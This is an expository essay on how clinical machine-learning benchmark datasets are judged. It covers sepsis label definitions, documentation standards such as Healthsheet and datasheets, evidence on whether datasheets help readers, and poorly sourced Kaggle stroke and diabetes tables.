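# Dataset quality in healthcare machine learning, and documentation as a test of a good benchmark

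## What a clinical benchmark dataset is, and why its quality has no agreed definition

A clinical benchmark dataset is a shared collection of health data, with a fixed task and scoring rule, that researchers use to compare machine-learning models. The data may be hospital records, X-rays, photographs of skin or, for language models, medical questions. Algorithms fit a model's rules to examples, so no programmer has to write them. In medicine the examples mostly come from patients, so the rules depend a good deal on who those patients were and how their data were recorded.

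Medicine took the idea of shared tests from computer vision. Researchers there began competing on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 2010, and the winning error rate fell from 28% that year to 3% in 2016. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017), in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*, contrasted this with their own field, where data and task definitions varied between studies and progress was hard to measure. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks*, list the parts of a benchmark as a public dataset, a standardised task, reference labels, and an agreed evaluation protocol and metrics. These parts are now fairly uncontroversial, but there is no agreement on how good the data must be.

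### From patient records to a score

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, early in an intensive care stay, a patient's risk of dying before discharge. Each patient's record contains the age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory results that staff and monitors noted in the first hours. Each record also has a *label*, the answer against which researchers score a model's output. Here the label is "died" or "survived". In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its risk estimates fit the labels. Researchers then run the model on patients whose records were not used in training and compare the estimates with what happened. The *data split* divides the dataset into parts for training, tuning (choosing the model's settings) and testing.

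Harutyunyan and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind. They took 42,276 stays by 33,798 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, and defined four tasks: death in hospital, physiological decline, length of stay, and the presence of 25 conditions. They published their code so anyone with access to MIMIC-III could rebuild the same data and compare a new model against the same baselines.

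The score comes from a metric. For predicting death, this is usually the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Suppose the test set has two patients who died, with predicted risks of 0.8 and 0.3, and three who survived, with predicted risks of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The model correctly orders five of the six possible pairs of one patient who died and one survivor, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average.

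Halving all five predictions leaves the AUROC at 0.83, even though each patient's predicted risk is now half what it was. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% die. Harutyunyan and colleagues plotted calibration but included no formal measure of it in the benchmark. Their plots showed that logistic regression, the simplest model they tried, consistently overestimated the risk of death. Nine years later, Lin and colleagues still criticize most radiology benchmarks for scoring ranking but not calibration.

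Scores are comparable only when the task, split, label and metric are the same, and any of these can easily change. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017), which draws on the same Boston database, uses five versions of the label: death in hospital, within two days, within three days, within 30 days and within a year. Comparing an AUROC of 0.85 on one of these with 0.85 on another is not very informative.

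*Metadata* is information about the data, such as the ward, the make of monitor or the patient's age. *Provenance* covers who collected the data, where, when and from which patients, and what happened to the data afterwards. A *curator* builds and releases a dataset, and a *user* trains or tests models on it. A *datasheet* is a structured set of questions and answers in which the curator describes how the dataset was made, what it contains and how people should use it. *Data completeness* is the share of expected values present in the records, whereas *documentation completeness* is the share of relevant questions about a dataset that its documentation answers. A mortality dataset could have complete blood pressure data, with a value for every patient and every hour, but incomplete documentation that omits which hospital the patients were in.

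*Representativeness* is how closely the patients and conditions in a dataset match those the model will be used on. Intensive-care patients in Boston may not be representative of patients at a rural clinic. *Dataset bias* is a systematic distortion in which patients are recorded, what staff measure or how the data are labeled. If a hospital discharges dying patients to a hospice, they appear in its records as survivors. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the disease. If a dataset combines records from two hospitals and one takes the sickest patients, a model can score well by using that hospital's date format as a predictor.

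*Leakage* means that test information reaches the model during training and inflates its score, as when one of a patient's stays is in the training set and another is in the test set. With language models, it can take the form of *contamination*, in which the test questions were already in the model's training text, perhaps as a published case history that includes the outcome. *External validation*, or testing on data from a different place or period than the training data, exposes some of these faults. It is less useful for checking *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. One model might predict death from how ill patients are and another from signs that doctors have stopped treating them, and both could have the same AUROC. *Fitness for purpose* is the view that one can judge data quality only against a stated use.

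### Four functions, and how they conflict

Panch, Pollard and colleagues (2020), in *Yes, but will it work for my patients?*, said that a clinical benchmark dataset should let people build clinically relevant algorithms, allow like-for-like comparison of how those algorithms perform, make results reproducible, and exert a "normative influence" on which diseases and which patients stand to benefit. This influence arises because researchers work on the problems for which they can get data, so whoever assembles a popular benchmark in effect decides whose illnesses get priority, usually without meaning to.

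These four can conflict when a curator has to decide, for example, how to handle a missing blood test. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they fear that a patient's circulation is failing, so many records have no lactate value. A curator can fill the gaps with an average, which gives every team the same complete table and makes their results easier to compare. But this removes information, because the missing value meant that nobody thought the patient ill enough to test. Any model used on a real ward will also have to handle missing values like these.

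Panch and colleagues mostly prefer messy data to cleaned data. They argue that heavy cleaning can introduce its own biases, and that curators should avoid filling in missing values or at least be wary of it. They also expect scores on clean benchmarks to differ from performance in practice. To address this, they propose adding local benchmark datasets, which a hospital or group of hospitals would assemble from its own unprocessed data and use to check a model before relying on it. These tests would be more realistic, but scores would be harder to compare between hospitals because they come from different patients.

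Improving a dataset also makes results harder to compare. Panch and colleagues want curators to release a series of better versions as users discover faults, but a score on the second version is not comparable with a score on the first, so somebody has to rerun the old models on the new version. Adibi, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* that the group discussing public datasets at the Machine Learning for Health symposium in Vancouver in December 2024 had no answer for how to get researchers to do this.

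Privacy protections make it hard for a benchmark to be both reproducible and representative of patients. Other groups can reproduce a result only if they can get the data, and a curator usually has to remove anything that might identify someone before sharing it. As Panch and colleagues note, that typically means leaving out rare cases, which excludes people with rare diseases from a benchmark that was supposed to draw attention to them. Asking each patient to opt in also skews the sample, because the most engaged patients are the most likely to agree.

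Reproducibility requires shared code as well as shared records. At the same symposium, the share of submissions that promised to release their code was 66% in 2020 and 73% in 2021. Without the code, another team has to guess how the original team turned raw records into the model's input table. Adibi and colleagues report that this preprocessing has become so much a part of model design that many models run only on data sampled at one particular rate.

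Panch and colleagues concede that the fourth function is "necessarily subjective", and leave it to national and local health systems to decide what matters to their populations. If a benchmark's quality depends partly on whose illnesses it covers, a health ministry in Malawi and a hospital group in Massachusetts can rate the same dataset differently and both be right.

### Why no standard emerged

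Hardly any of these data were collected for research. In *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, Verheij, Curcin and colleagues (2018) start from the fact that staff keep records primarily to manage the care of individual patients, and ask whether such records are fit for other uses. What gets measured depends on what a doctor suspected. Participants in a round-table discussion in Vancouver gave the example of MRI scans, which doctors typically order only for suspected cases, so a collection of scans is far from a representative sample of the population. They also estimated that researchers define or interpret up to half of variables wrongly. Nobody had counted, but the estimate came from people who work with these records.

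*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a manually checked set of pneumonia cases with the results of a naive automatic search of the records. The two roughly agreed, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured mortality. Narrowing the selection of patients improved the result but risked introducing new biases that would be hard to estimate. This makes it hard to write a standard with a threshold such as "95% of entries correct", because a few errors among the patients who died can distort the results more than many errors elsewhere.

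Definitions of disease vary as well. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a review, notes that death rates differ between hospitals but the definition of death in hospital typically does not. Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, is harder to define because no field in the record settles whether a patient had it, so researchers have to infer it from other entries. The current consensus definition, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection together with a rise of at least two points on a score of organ failure. It does not specify when sepsis begins, and a model meant to give early warning requires that time.

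Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, found that the literature dates the start of sepsis in three ways: when the organs fail, when doctors first suspect infection, or at whichever comes earlier. They trained three types of model under each definition, all on MIMIC-III. Under any one definition, the best model's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than the others', but changing the definition moved scores by up to 0.06. The best model under the least favourable definition scored 0.829, lower than the 0.844 of the worst model under the most favourable one, so someone comparing two papers that used different definitions could easily pick the weaker model. Much of the gap came from the choice of patients. The team had excluded everyone who developed sepsis within four hours of arrival, which removed different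 people under each definition. The differences shrank when they applied the strictest exclusion under all three definitions.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model's predictions against three official definitions of sepsis. They took a widely used commercial model, which they had trained locally on the Sepsis-3 definition, and ran it on 198,494 visits to the hospitals of one Massachusetts health system in 2024. They computed both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when a model catches most of the cases without raising many false alarms.

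| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The model looks best on SEP-1 by one metric and on Sepsis-3 by the other, though part of the difference in AUPRC simply reflects how many cases each definition counts. None of the three definitions is a mistake. Each serves the people who wrote it, and a benchmark has to pick one. The study also bears on the lactate problem. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before doctors first ordered a lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped to 0.75, which suggests that some of the model's apparent skill was the doctors' own suspicion coming back through the record. (The AUPRC rose, to 0.38,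 so the picture is not entirely one of loss.)

Privacy law limits how far a user can inspect a released dataset. The US rule lists 18 identifiers and no longer restricts disclosure once a curator has removed them. Cohen and colleagues needed antibiotic records to detect suspected infection, so they wanted to exclude the years before 2004, when the Boston hospital had recorded antibiotics only patchily. But de-identification had removed the year of admission, and they could see only which of two computer systems held each record. They therefore discarded every patient in the older system, which was in use until 2008, and presumably lost several years of usable data.

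Curators cannot foresee how people will use a dataset. Hospital staff in Boston kept their notes to treat patients. Harutyunyan and colleagues turned those notes into four prediction tasks, and another team soon used their code to predict readmission, which was not one of the four. In a new medical area, the first published paper tends to become the standard for comparison, and later papers reuse its data, labels and metric whether or not anyone has examined them closely. By the end of 2024, the Vancouver participants saw no clear consensus on splits, task definitions or metrics even for a heavily used collection of chest X-rays. Adibi and colleagues add that no existing benchmark built on long-term patient records had been used for comparison in more than nine studies.

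People who make these datasets describe quality as depending partly on the data and partly on its use. Between August 2022 and January 2023, interviewers asked 20 dataset creators, 18 of whom also did machine-learning research, what makes health data ready for AI. Between them, they had worked on 16 collections, including MIMIC and the UK Biobank. They treated four properties as belonging to the data whatever its use: accuracy (above all, clear labels and an explanation of how they were produced), completeness, consistency, and ethical acquisition, which mostly meant consent broad enough to cover reuse. Two more properties, fitness for the task and the likely effect on society, depended on the use. The interviewees also named conditions that help people produce good datasets, including open access, documentation, mixed teams and professional rewards for the work. They were less enthusiastic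 about formal standards. Some teams had followed standards from the start, while others improvised, and one interviewee thought existing standards left decisions that matter for machine learning unrecorded. Strict enforcement might also exclude data from poorer clinics, whose patients are already underrepresented in the datasets.

The sample was small, at 20 of the 93 people invited, and all of them were judging their own field. Their division between properties of the data and properties of its use also seems less sound given the sepsis results. They count accuracy as a property of the data, yet a SEP-1 label can be accurate for a hospital's quality report and wrong for a study of Sepsis-3.

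### Claims that a standard now exists

In *How PD IEC PAS 63621:2026 sets a new benchmark*, the British standards organisation BSI presents a new international specification as the unified data-management framework that the medical-device sector had lacked "until now". The specification, *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026), comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers the data behind a device from planning through to disposal, and an annex describes 17 quality characteristics. However, it covers only high-level process and leaves the format and detailed content of the documentation to the manufacturer. According to BSI, each organisation still has to define its own model of data quality. Documents of this type lapse automatically after four years.

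Earlier standards are similar. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Quality Management of Datasets for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022) covers responsibilities, record-keeping and quality control over the life of a dataset. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) applies to any industry and "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". ISO's *Health informatics — Data Governance and Quality*, which is specific to health data, was still a committee draft in January 2026. Two companies could follow all of these documents faithfully and still end up with data of very different quality, and the documents would give little help to a researcher choosing between two public datasets.

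Clark, Caufield and colleagues (2024), in *AI-readiness Criteria for Biomedical Data*, come closer because they grade datasets. Working in Bridge2AI, a US National Institutes of Health programme, they propose criteria along seven dimensions, which they have applied to the programme's four main datasets and recommend for wide adoption. Yet in the April 2026 version they write that adequate standardised definitions of AI-readiness "remain elusive". They mark individual criteria as passed or failed but decline to give a dataset an overall verdict, because they hold that readiness depends on context. Each dataset therefore gets a profile, with no rule for choosing between one that is strong on provenance and one that is strong on ethics. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*, a more recent guide for physicians, uses scores, but without empirically derived thresholds or evidence that two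 assessors would reach the same result.

Other authors are still listing what a good benchmark should have. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* asks for several centres, consistent annotation, defined splits and common metrics. Lin and colleagues add rare cases, results for each subgroup of patients, and tests across different scanners. These lists overlap most on documentation. Lin and colleagues ask curators to document how they selected patients, processed the data and settled disagreements over labels. The Vancouver group wanted a record of the whole path from raw data to prediction, and Clark and colleagues require a datasheet that both people and machines can read.

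## Healthsheet: choosing benchmarks by their documentation

If documentation is where these lists overlap most, a researcher choosing between two public datasets could simply take the better documented one. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022), in *Healthsheet*, proposed roughly this. Healthsheet is a long datasheet designed for health data. The authors, all at Google Research, give their argument in a few sentences near the end of the paper. With the step they leave implicit written in, it runs:

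1. Better algorithms are not enough, because researchers also need good datasets on which to evaluate them.
2. The field has no common standard for what counts as a good health dataset.
3. Complete documentation in a standard form lets users see what a dataset contains, how its curators made it and where it falls short.
4. Researchers should therefore select benchmark datasets for complete documentation that follows a common standard, which would make their comparisons of models reliable and ethical.

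Choosing benchmarks by their documentation is one of six expected benefits described in Healthsheet. The others are that experiments will use data representative of real patients and applications, users will find biases more easily, researchers will be able to analyse old datasets in retrospect, audits will become easier, and the community will review and revise the questionnaire as its needs change. Documentation could plausibly produce most of these benefits, but not representative data, because truthfully recording that every patient came from one hospital doesn't add patients from anywhere else. One expert interviewed for the paper hoped for something more modest, saying that a dataset need not represent everyone "as long as you know that from the beginning".

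### The original datasheet

The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish a sheet with every component, however simple, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that people who make datasets do the same. Their questions follow the life of a dataset in seven groups:

- Motivation: why the creators made the dataset, and who paid for it.
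- Composition: what each record represents, what is missing, whether the records are a sample of something larger, and which errors the creators know about.
- Collection: who gathered the data, how and when, and whether the people in it consented.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators did to the raw data, and whether they kept a copy.
- Uses: what people have already done with the data, and what they should not do with it.
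- Distribution: who can get the data, and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, issues updates and keeps the old versions.

Dataset creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change the plan. A hospital that has to explain whether its sample represents a larger population might decide to recruit at a second site. Gebru and colleagues spent about a year revising the questions, partly by watching product teams at two large American technology companies use them. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so the authors spread them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the authors also replaced questions about compliance with factual ones that need no legal judgement.

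Gebru and colleagues claimed less for datasheets than Rostamzadeh's team later did for Healthsheet. They wrote that the questions are not a checklist and that creators in different fields should adapt them. They also wrote that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's contents or demonstrate construct validity, though it may reveal a lack of validity. They wanted datasheets to help creators reflect and users make informed choices, and they did not suggest ranking datasets by how many questions were answered.

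### What Healthsheet adds

Rostamzadeh's team kept the original questions almost intact. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, split both questionnaires into single items of information. They counted 47 items in the original and 67 in Healthsheet, which covers 98% of the original's. The main additions are these:

| Added part | Sample question, reworded | A fault the answer could expose |
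|---|---|---|
| Versions | What changed since the last version, and why? | Two papers report scores on "the same" dataset but used different patients |
| Accessibility and inclusion criteria | Could someone with a motor disability take part, and in which languages? | A smartphone study leaves out the people whose disease is most severe |
| Demographic data | Did patients state their own ethnicity, or did someone else record it? | Error rates for each ethnic group depend on a clerk's guesses |
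| Devices | Which models of scanner, heart monitor or phone produced the data? | The model works on only one manufacturer's machines |
| Labelling | Which definition did the label follow, and how often did labellers agree? | The label is a crude proxy, or doctors could not agree on it |
| Confounding factors | Did one device record the healthy patients and another the ill ones? | The model identifies the device instead of the disease |

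Healthsheet includes questions about versions because hospital databases tend to grow, and many come without tasks or labels, which other researchers add later. A version has substantially different patients or types of data, while a sub-version has a smaller change, such as an added task and its labels. Most benchmarks built on a hospital database would be sub-versions, and each would need its own answers.

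Multiple sclerosis prompted much of Healthsheet's section on accessibility. The disease can cause tremor and poor eyesight, so a study that collects data through a phone app may lose patients with these symptoms, whose data are most needed. Restricted samples can also affect the measurements. The EDSS, the most common disability scale for multiple sclerosis, originated as a scale for men in US Army hospitals during the Second World War.

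The most contested question was about the curators' own demographics. Rostamzadeh and colleagues included it in a draft because research teams influence which diseases get funding. Sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, receives far less research funding than cystic fibrosis, a genetic disorder of similar severity that mainly affects white people. Most interviewees wanted to keep the question, but four would have prioritized others. One objection was that a cystic fibrosis dataset remains a cystic fibrosis dataset whoever built it. The researchers decided to keep the question and add one on the curators' expertise, but of the two, only the expertise question appears in the filled-in example they published.

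The questions about labelling are the most detailed. A curator has to state whether each label is a gold standard, such as a biopsy result for cancer, or a proxy computed from other entries. For a proxy, the curator also has to give the definition and the tables used. If people assigned the labels, the curator reports how many people did so, their backgrounds, the guidelines they were given, how often they agreed, how disagreements were handled, how long each record took, and how much they were paid.

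### What the experts wanted to know

The team developed these questions by interviewing 21 experts, including seven with clinical expertise and six who did research on machine learning for health. The team recruited the first interviewees by email and others through referrals. Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and three hours, and the experts worked through a draft of the questionnaire with the interviewers.

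Most of them named unclear or missing metadata, subjective labels, and inclusion criteria as the concerns most likely to affect results. One described going back and forth with a data provider to establish whether "sex" meant sex at birth or the gender that patients reported. Another asked whether a heart attack in the data meant a positive blood test or a set of symptoms, because the choice can exclude women and ethnic minorities. The same person said that if they heard which neonatal unit a set of X-rays came from, they would know what that implied about the babies, "but most people don't". This is a good practical case for datasheets, because the people who worked with the patients know much of what determines whether a dataset suits a task, and a user elsewhere cannot work it out from the files.

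All 21 participants said they would use Healthsheets if datasets came with them. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people asking had designed the questionnaire, and reading a Healthsheet someone else has filled in takes little effort. No patients took part, which the authors acknowledge as a gap.

### Trials on three datasets

The team tried the questionnaire on three public datasets: MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database from Boston; MSOAC, a collection of clinical-trial data on multiple sclerosis; and Floodlight, in which people with the disease test themselves on their smartphones. The team had not created any of these datasets, so they had to search official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles for answers.

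The Healthsheet team could only assume, from Floodlight's website, that the drug company Roche had funded it. MIMIC-III was the only one of the three datasets whose curators had published summary statistics. The team found it especially hard to learn how staff or machines had acquired each piece of data. For some fields this remained unknown even in MIMIC-III, which they had chosen partly for its detailed documentation. They often could not establish who had curated the data, and they pointed out that outsiders can only guess at the true motives for creating a dataset.

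The completed sheet for MIMIC-III describes data on 46,520 patients from one medical centre between 2001 and 2012, about 71% of them white. It also explains that laboratory results appear twice because the software copied them into the patient's chart. However, the team found no answer to ten questions, including whether anyone had audited the data, which devices measured heart rate, what the inclusion criteria were, and whether anyone had told the patients about the data collection. The labelling section is blank because MIMIC-III has no labels.

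At least one answer in the MIMIC-III healthsheet is wrong. Asked whether preprocessing had excluded any patients, the team gave the criteria from a separate study, which was about removing breathing tubes and used the successor database, MIMIC-IV. A reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that MIMIC-III contains nobody under 18 and only patients who had been on a ventilator. This mistake supports the proposal by Rostamzadeh and colleagues that a dataset's owners should verify every answer.

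### Two datasets that answer 80% of the questions

Healthsheet has no score or threshold, so anyone selecting benchmarks by completeness has to decide how to measure it. The obvious way is to count answers. The published template has 83 entries, made up of 75 questions and eight boxes for other comments.

Suppose the curators of two datasets for predicting acute kidney injury each answer 60 of the 75 questions, or 80%. The curator of dataset A skips all 13 questions on distribution and maintenance, and two more on how to cite the data and where to find papers that use it. The curator of dataset B skips ten of the 13 questions on distribution and maintenance, and all five on labelling.

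A user of dataset A may have trouble getting permission or reporting an error, but knows which patients count as having kidney injury and who decided. A user of dataset B knows neither, and kidney injury has several definitions. In Cohen and colleagues' sepsis study, the choice of definition could change scores more than the choice of model did. Teams that compete on dataset B can compare their models with each other because they all use the same labels, but they cannot say what the winning model predicts or compare its score with results on any other dataset.

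Raising the threshold would not help much. A curator who leaves the labelling section blank and answers everything else gets 70 out of 75, or 93%. Counting the many sub-questions on labelling separately, giving them extra weight or making them compulsory would lower that figure. These changes are all sensible, but each requires deciding which facts matter most in a benchmark, and the argument for Healthsheet started from the lack of agreement on that.

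The choice of template has a similar effect. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the questionnaire for machine translation and is meant for experts who did not create the data they describe. It drops every question on preprocessing and labelling, because such experts would most likely not know the answers. A dataset could be 100% complete on this template with nothing recorded about its labels. Heinke and colleagues found that Healthsheet itself covers only 29 of the 51 items (57%) in the later consensus recommendations, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* does offer a score for biomedical datasets, based on a shortened form of the original datasheet. It counts 57 questions in the original, whereas Heinke and colleagues count 56.

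MIMIC-III shows how awkward it is to count answered questions in practice. Its sheet also answers roughly 60 of the 75 questions (80%) if partial answers count, or 60 of 70 (86%) if the labelling questions are treated as inapplicable. Both figures include the mistaken answer about excluded patients. Neither applies to a benchmark built on MIMIC-III, because the benchmark adds a task, labels and a selection of patients that the original sheet does not describe.

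Even a perfect sheet would not make a dataset good. If all the scans in a dataset came from one hospital, and a single trainee labelled each scan once, in a hurry, the curator could answer all 75 questions truthfully and still have a poor benchmark. A careful team may also produce excellent labels but write very little down, which leaves an outsider no way to tell their dataset from a careless one. So documentation mostly determines whether anyone can judge a dataset, and people choosing a benchmark still have to judge the quality of the data it describes.

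Rostamzadeh and colleagues might well agree, since they call transparency a means and not an end, and much of the paper presents Healthsheet as a diagnostic tool. A narrower version of their conclusion is easier to defend. A researcher could reject any benchmark whose documentation lacks the answers that the planned comparison depends on, such as how the label is defined, and then assess the answers the remaining benchmarks give on their merits.

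### Whether reading a datasheet helps

That version still assumes that people who read a datasheet notice the problems it describes. In the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested this assumption on 23 people who worked with machine learning, about a third of them students (the experiment also appeared separately in 2021). Each participant had to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat thieves. Each received 171 sample photographs, which Boyd had deliberately skewed so that about 89% showed people who looked white and 71% showed men.

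Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they worked. Boyd then asked them increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without. The difference favors datasheets, but the sample is small, and a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if datasheets had no effect (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.22). The gap was smaller for the skew in the photographs, which five of the 11 with a datasheet and four of the 12 without mentioned unprompted. By the end of the interviews, every participant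 had named some issue except one, who had a datasheet but never opened it.

The participants' comments as they worked are more informative than the counts. One person without a datasheet had already mentioned a project on bias in face recognition, but after opening the folder of mostly white faces, thought the data "almost uniformly distributed". Another, who had a datasheet, joked about not caring through most of it, then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people pictured. The answer was no, and the participant said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". That "no" affected the participant more than many of the fuller answers did, but a curator who wants to make a good impression has good reason to leave it out.

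Datasheets can also reassure people too much. One participant took the document's existence as a sign that others had already discussed the concerns about the data, but then read it critically. The four participants who considered replacing the dataset all had a datasheet. That is the closest the experiment comes to showing how people choose a benchmark, and it is somewhat encouraging.

It is unclear how far this carries over to medicine. Boyd looked for ethical concerns, not technical faults such as leakage or an odd definition of sepsis. The datasheet stated the bias outright, which many real datasheets would not do. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about race and policing.

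*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), a later study, reports a controlled experiment on how people document models. Its 16 participants built a new model on an existing dataset and updated the documentation to match. Some of them had DocML, a tool meant to nudge data scientists into documenting their work better. The experiment did not examine how people read dataset documentation, and its analysis was mainly qualitative.

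In 2024, Heinke and colleagues asked 29 people who produce or use health data to rate randomly assigned templates. Users judged the templates useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations, including every evaluation of Healthsheet. But they rated only the templates themselves, and no template received more than 11 ratings from users, so the result is better evidence that people want the information than that it helps them. Some respondents complained that Healthsheet lacked ethical approvals and consent, although it has questions on both, which suggests that they did not read all of it.

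### Widely cited, seldom written

Published datasheets are rare. The original datasheet paper had 574 citations when Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote, and they noted that very few of those who cited it had produced a datasheet. Heinke and colleagues later examined 1,332 of the 1,888 works that had cited it by March 2024, using keywords to decide which to read in full. They found that 64, fewer than 5%, contained or referred to a datasheet.

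Their wider search covered five documentation formats and included the code-sharing site GitHub. It found 176 datasheets in the original format, 11 of them for health datasets, and only two Healthsheets. One of those Healthsheets may be the MIMIC-III example, since the search included the paper that introduced Healthsheet. The searches ended in 2024 and could not reach companies' private documents, so they may have missed some. But the true number would have to be many times higher for Healthsheet to be a common standard.

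The other kinds of documentation that curators write tend to leave out what the interviewees most wanted. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) tests the documentation of 100 popular datasets of all kinds from four public repositories. Instructions for using the data were the most common information, while the processes that generated the data and the plans for maintaining it were very poorly documented. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) covers 7,433 dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on the sharing platform Hugging Face. Only about 2% included the section on considerations for using the data.

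Curators may not write datasheets because doing so takes time and earns little credit, according to the people Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed. One noted that institutions value publications above shared data when they decide on promotions. Another suggested that a curator might rather hide a dataset's peculiarities than describe them. A third thought curators would need "either a carrot or stick", such as a rule against accepting data without a standard sheet. Gebru and colleagues add that a datasheet can expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information.

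Curators still have some reasons to write a healthsheet. One interviewee was getting ten emails a day about where to find things in a dataset, and a single document could have answered many of them. Selecting benchmarks by their documentation would add another incentive, because curators want people to use and cite their data. But unless somebody checked the answers, it would reward curators more for filling in every field than for answering frankly.

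The clearest case of Healthsheet's adoption is AI-READI, a diabetes project within the Bridge2AI programme. Several project members also worked on the survey of documentation formats. The team chose Healthsheet because it was designed for health data, and Heinke and colleagues report that completing it took more than 15 people over two months. The University of Washington's *Flagship AI-ready dataset released in type 2 diabetes study* describes participants ranging from people without diabetes to people at various stages of it, and readings from environmental sensors in their homes.

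A separate datasheet for the same data, the AI-READI Consortium's *Flagship Dataset of Type 2 Diabetes from the AI-READI Project* (2024), reports 1,067 participants and a collection period of July 2023 to July 2024. It also notes that the curators removed information on sex, race, ethnicity and medication from this release. Users therefore know what is missing, but they cannot use this release to check whether a model works as well for women as for men. The FAIR Data Innovations Hub, which works on the project, has since announced a third version with additional eye scans, so anyone who reports a score also needs to say which version they used.

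Language models may reduce the work of writing datasheets. Bridge2AI's *D4D Examples* include datasheets that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated automatically for AI-READI and three other datasets. For the most complete sheets, experts checked and refined what AI had extracted from existing sources. Gebru and colleagues had opposed automation because they wanted dataset creators to think about their choices while they could still change them. An automated datasheet may still be enough for a user who only needs the facts, if the sources contain them. If they don't, a model drafting from published documents has the same problem as the team that tried to work out who had paid for Floodlight.

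## Kaggle stroke and diabetes data: widely used datasets of unknown origin

A datasheet can't be written without information about where the data came from, and some heavily used health datasets have none. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, was looking for data to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. He found many datasets on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload one. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that he tried to trace the data's origin and found no information.

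Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of these datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. The team chose them because both are large, public and used in many peer-reviewed papers, yet neither has a clear origin. Each is a table with one row per supposed patient. The stroke table has columns such as body mass index and smoking status, and a label for whether the person had a stroke. Because the team picked datasets that lacked provenance, their results can't show how common the problem is. Adrian Barnett, Gibson's supervisor and co-author, plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the team was "just unlucky", according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

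### Nine questions without an answer

Gibson and colleagues assessed provenance with TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what researchers should report when they publish a clinical prediction model. Most of it concerns the model and the paper. A filled-in *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, for instance, begins with whether the paper identifies the target population and the outcome. The team selected nine items that concern the data and looked for the required information about each dataset.

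These items partly overlap with Healthsheet's questions. Code & Cure's *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, a podcast by an AI researcher and an emergency physician, lists several of them: the data's source, the dates and setting of collection, any preprocessing or quality checks, the outcome, and how missing values were handled. According to QUT (2026), the datasets scored 0 out of 9.

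Counting how many documentation questions a dataset answers works for datasets this poorly documented, because a dataset that answers none scores zero however the questions are weighted. It is a poor way to choose between two well-documented datasets. A user of the stroke table cannot tell whether the patients were real, which country they lived in, or who diagnosed them. One of the two Kaggle datasets came with a notice that it was for educational purposes only, not research.

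### Signs that the records may not be real

These two tables have almost no missing values, although hospital records normally have gaps. They also contain thousands of duplicated patient records. Their documentation covers none of the nine items.

The podcast's hosts pointed out other oddities in the diabetes table, drawing on an earlier version of the study. The table has 100,000 rows but only 18 distinct values each for blood glucose and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. Real measurements from that many people would vary far more. Blood glucose and HbA1c should also rise and fall together, and both should be related to body mass index, but these associations were weak in the table.

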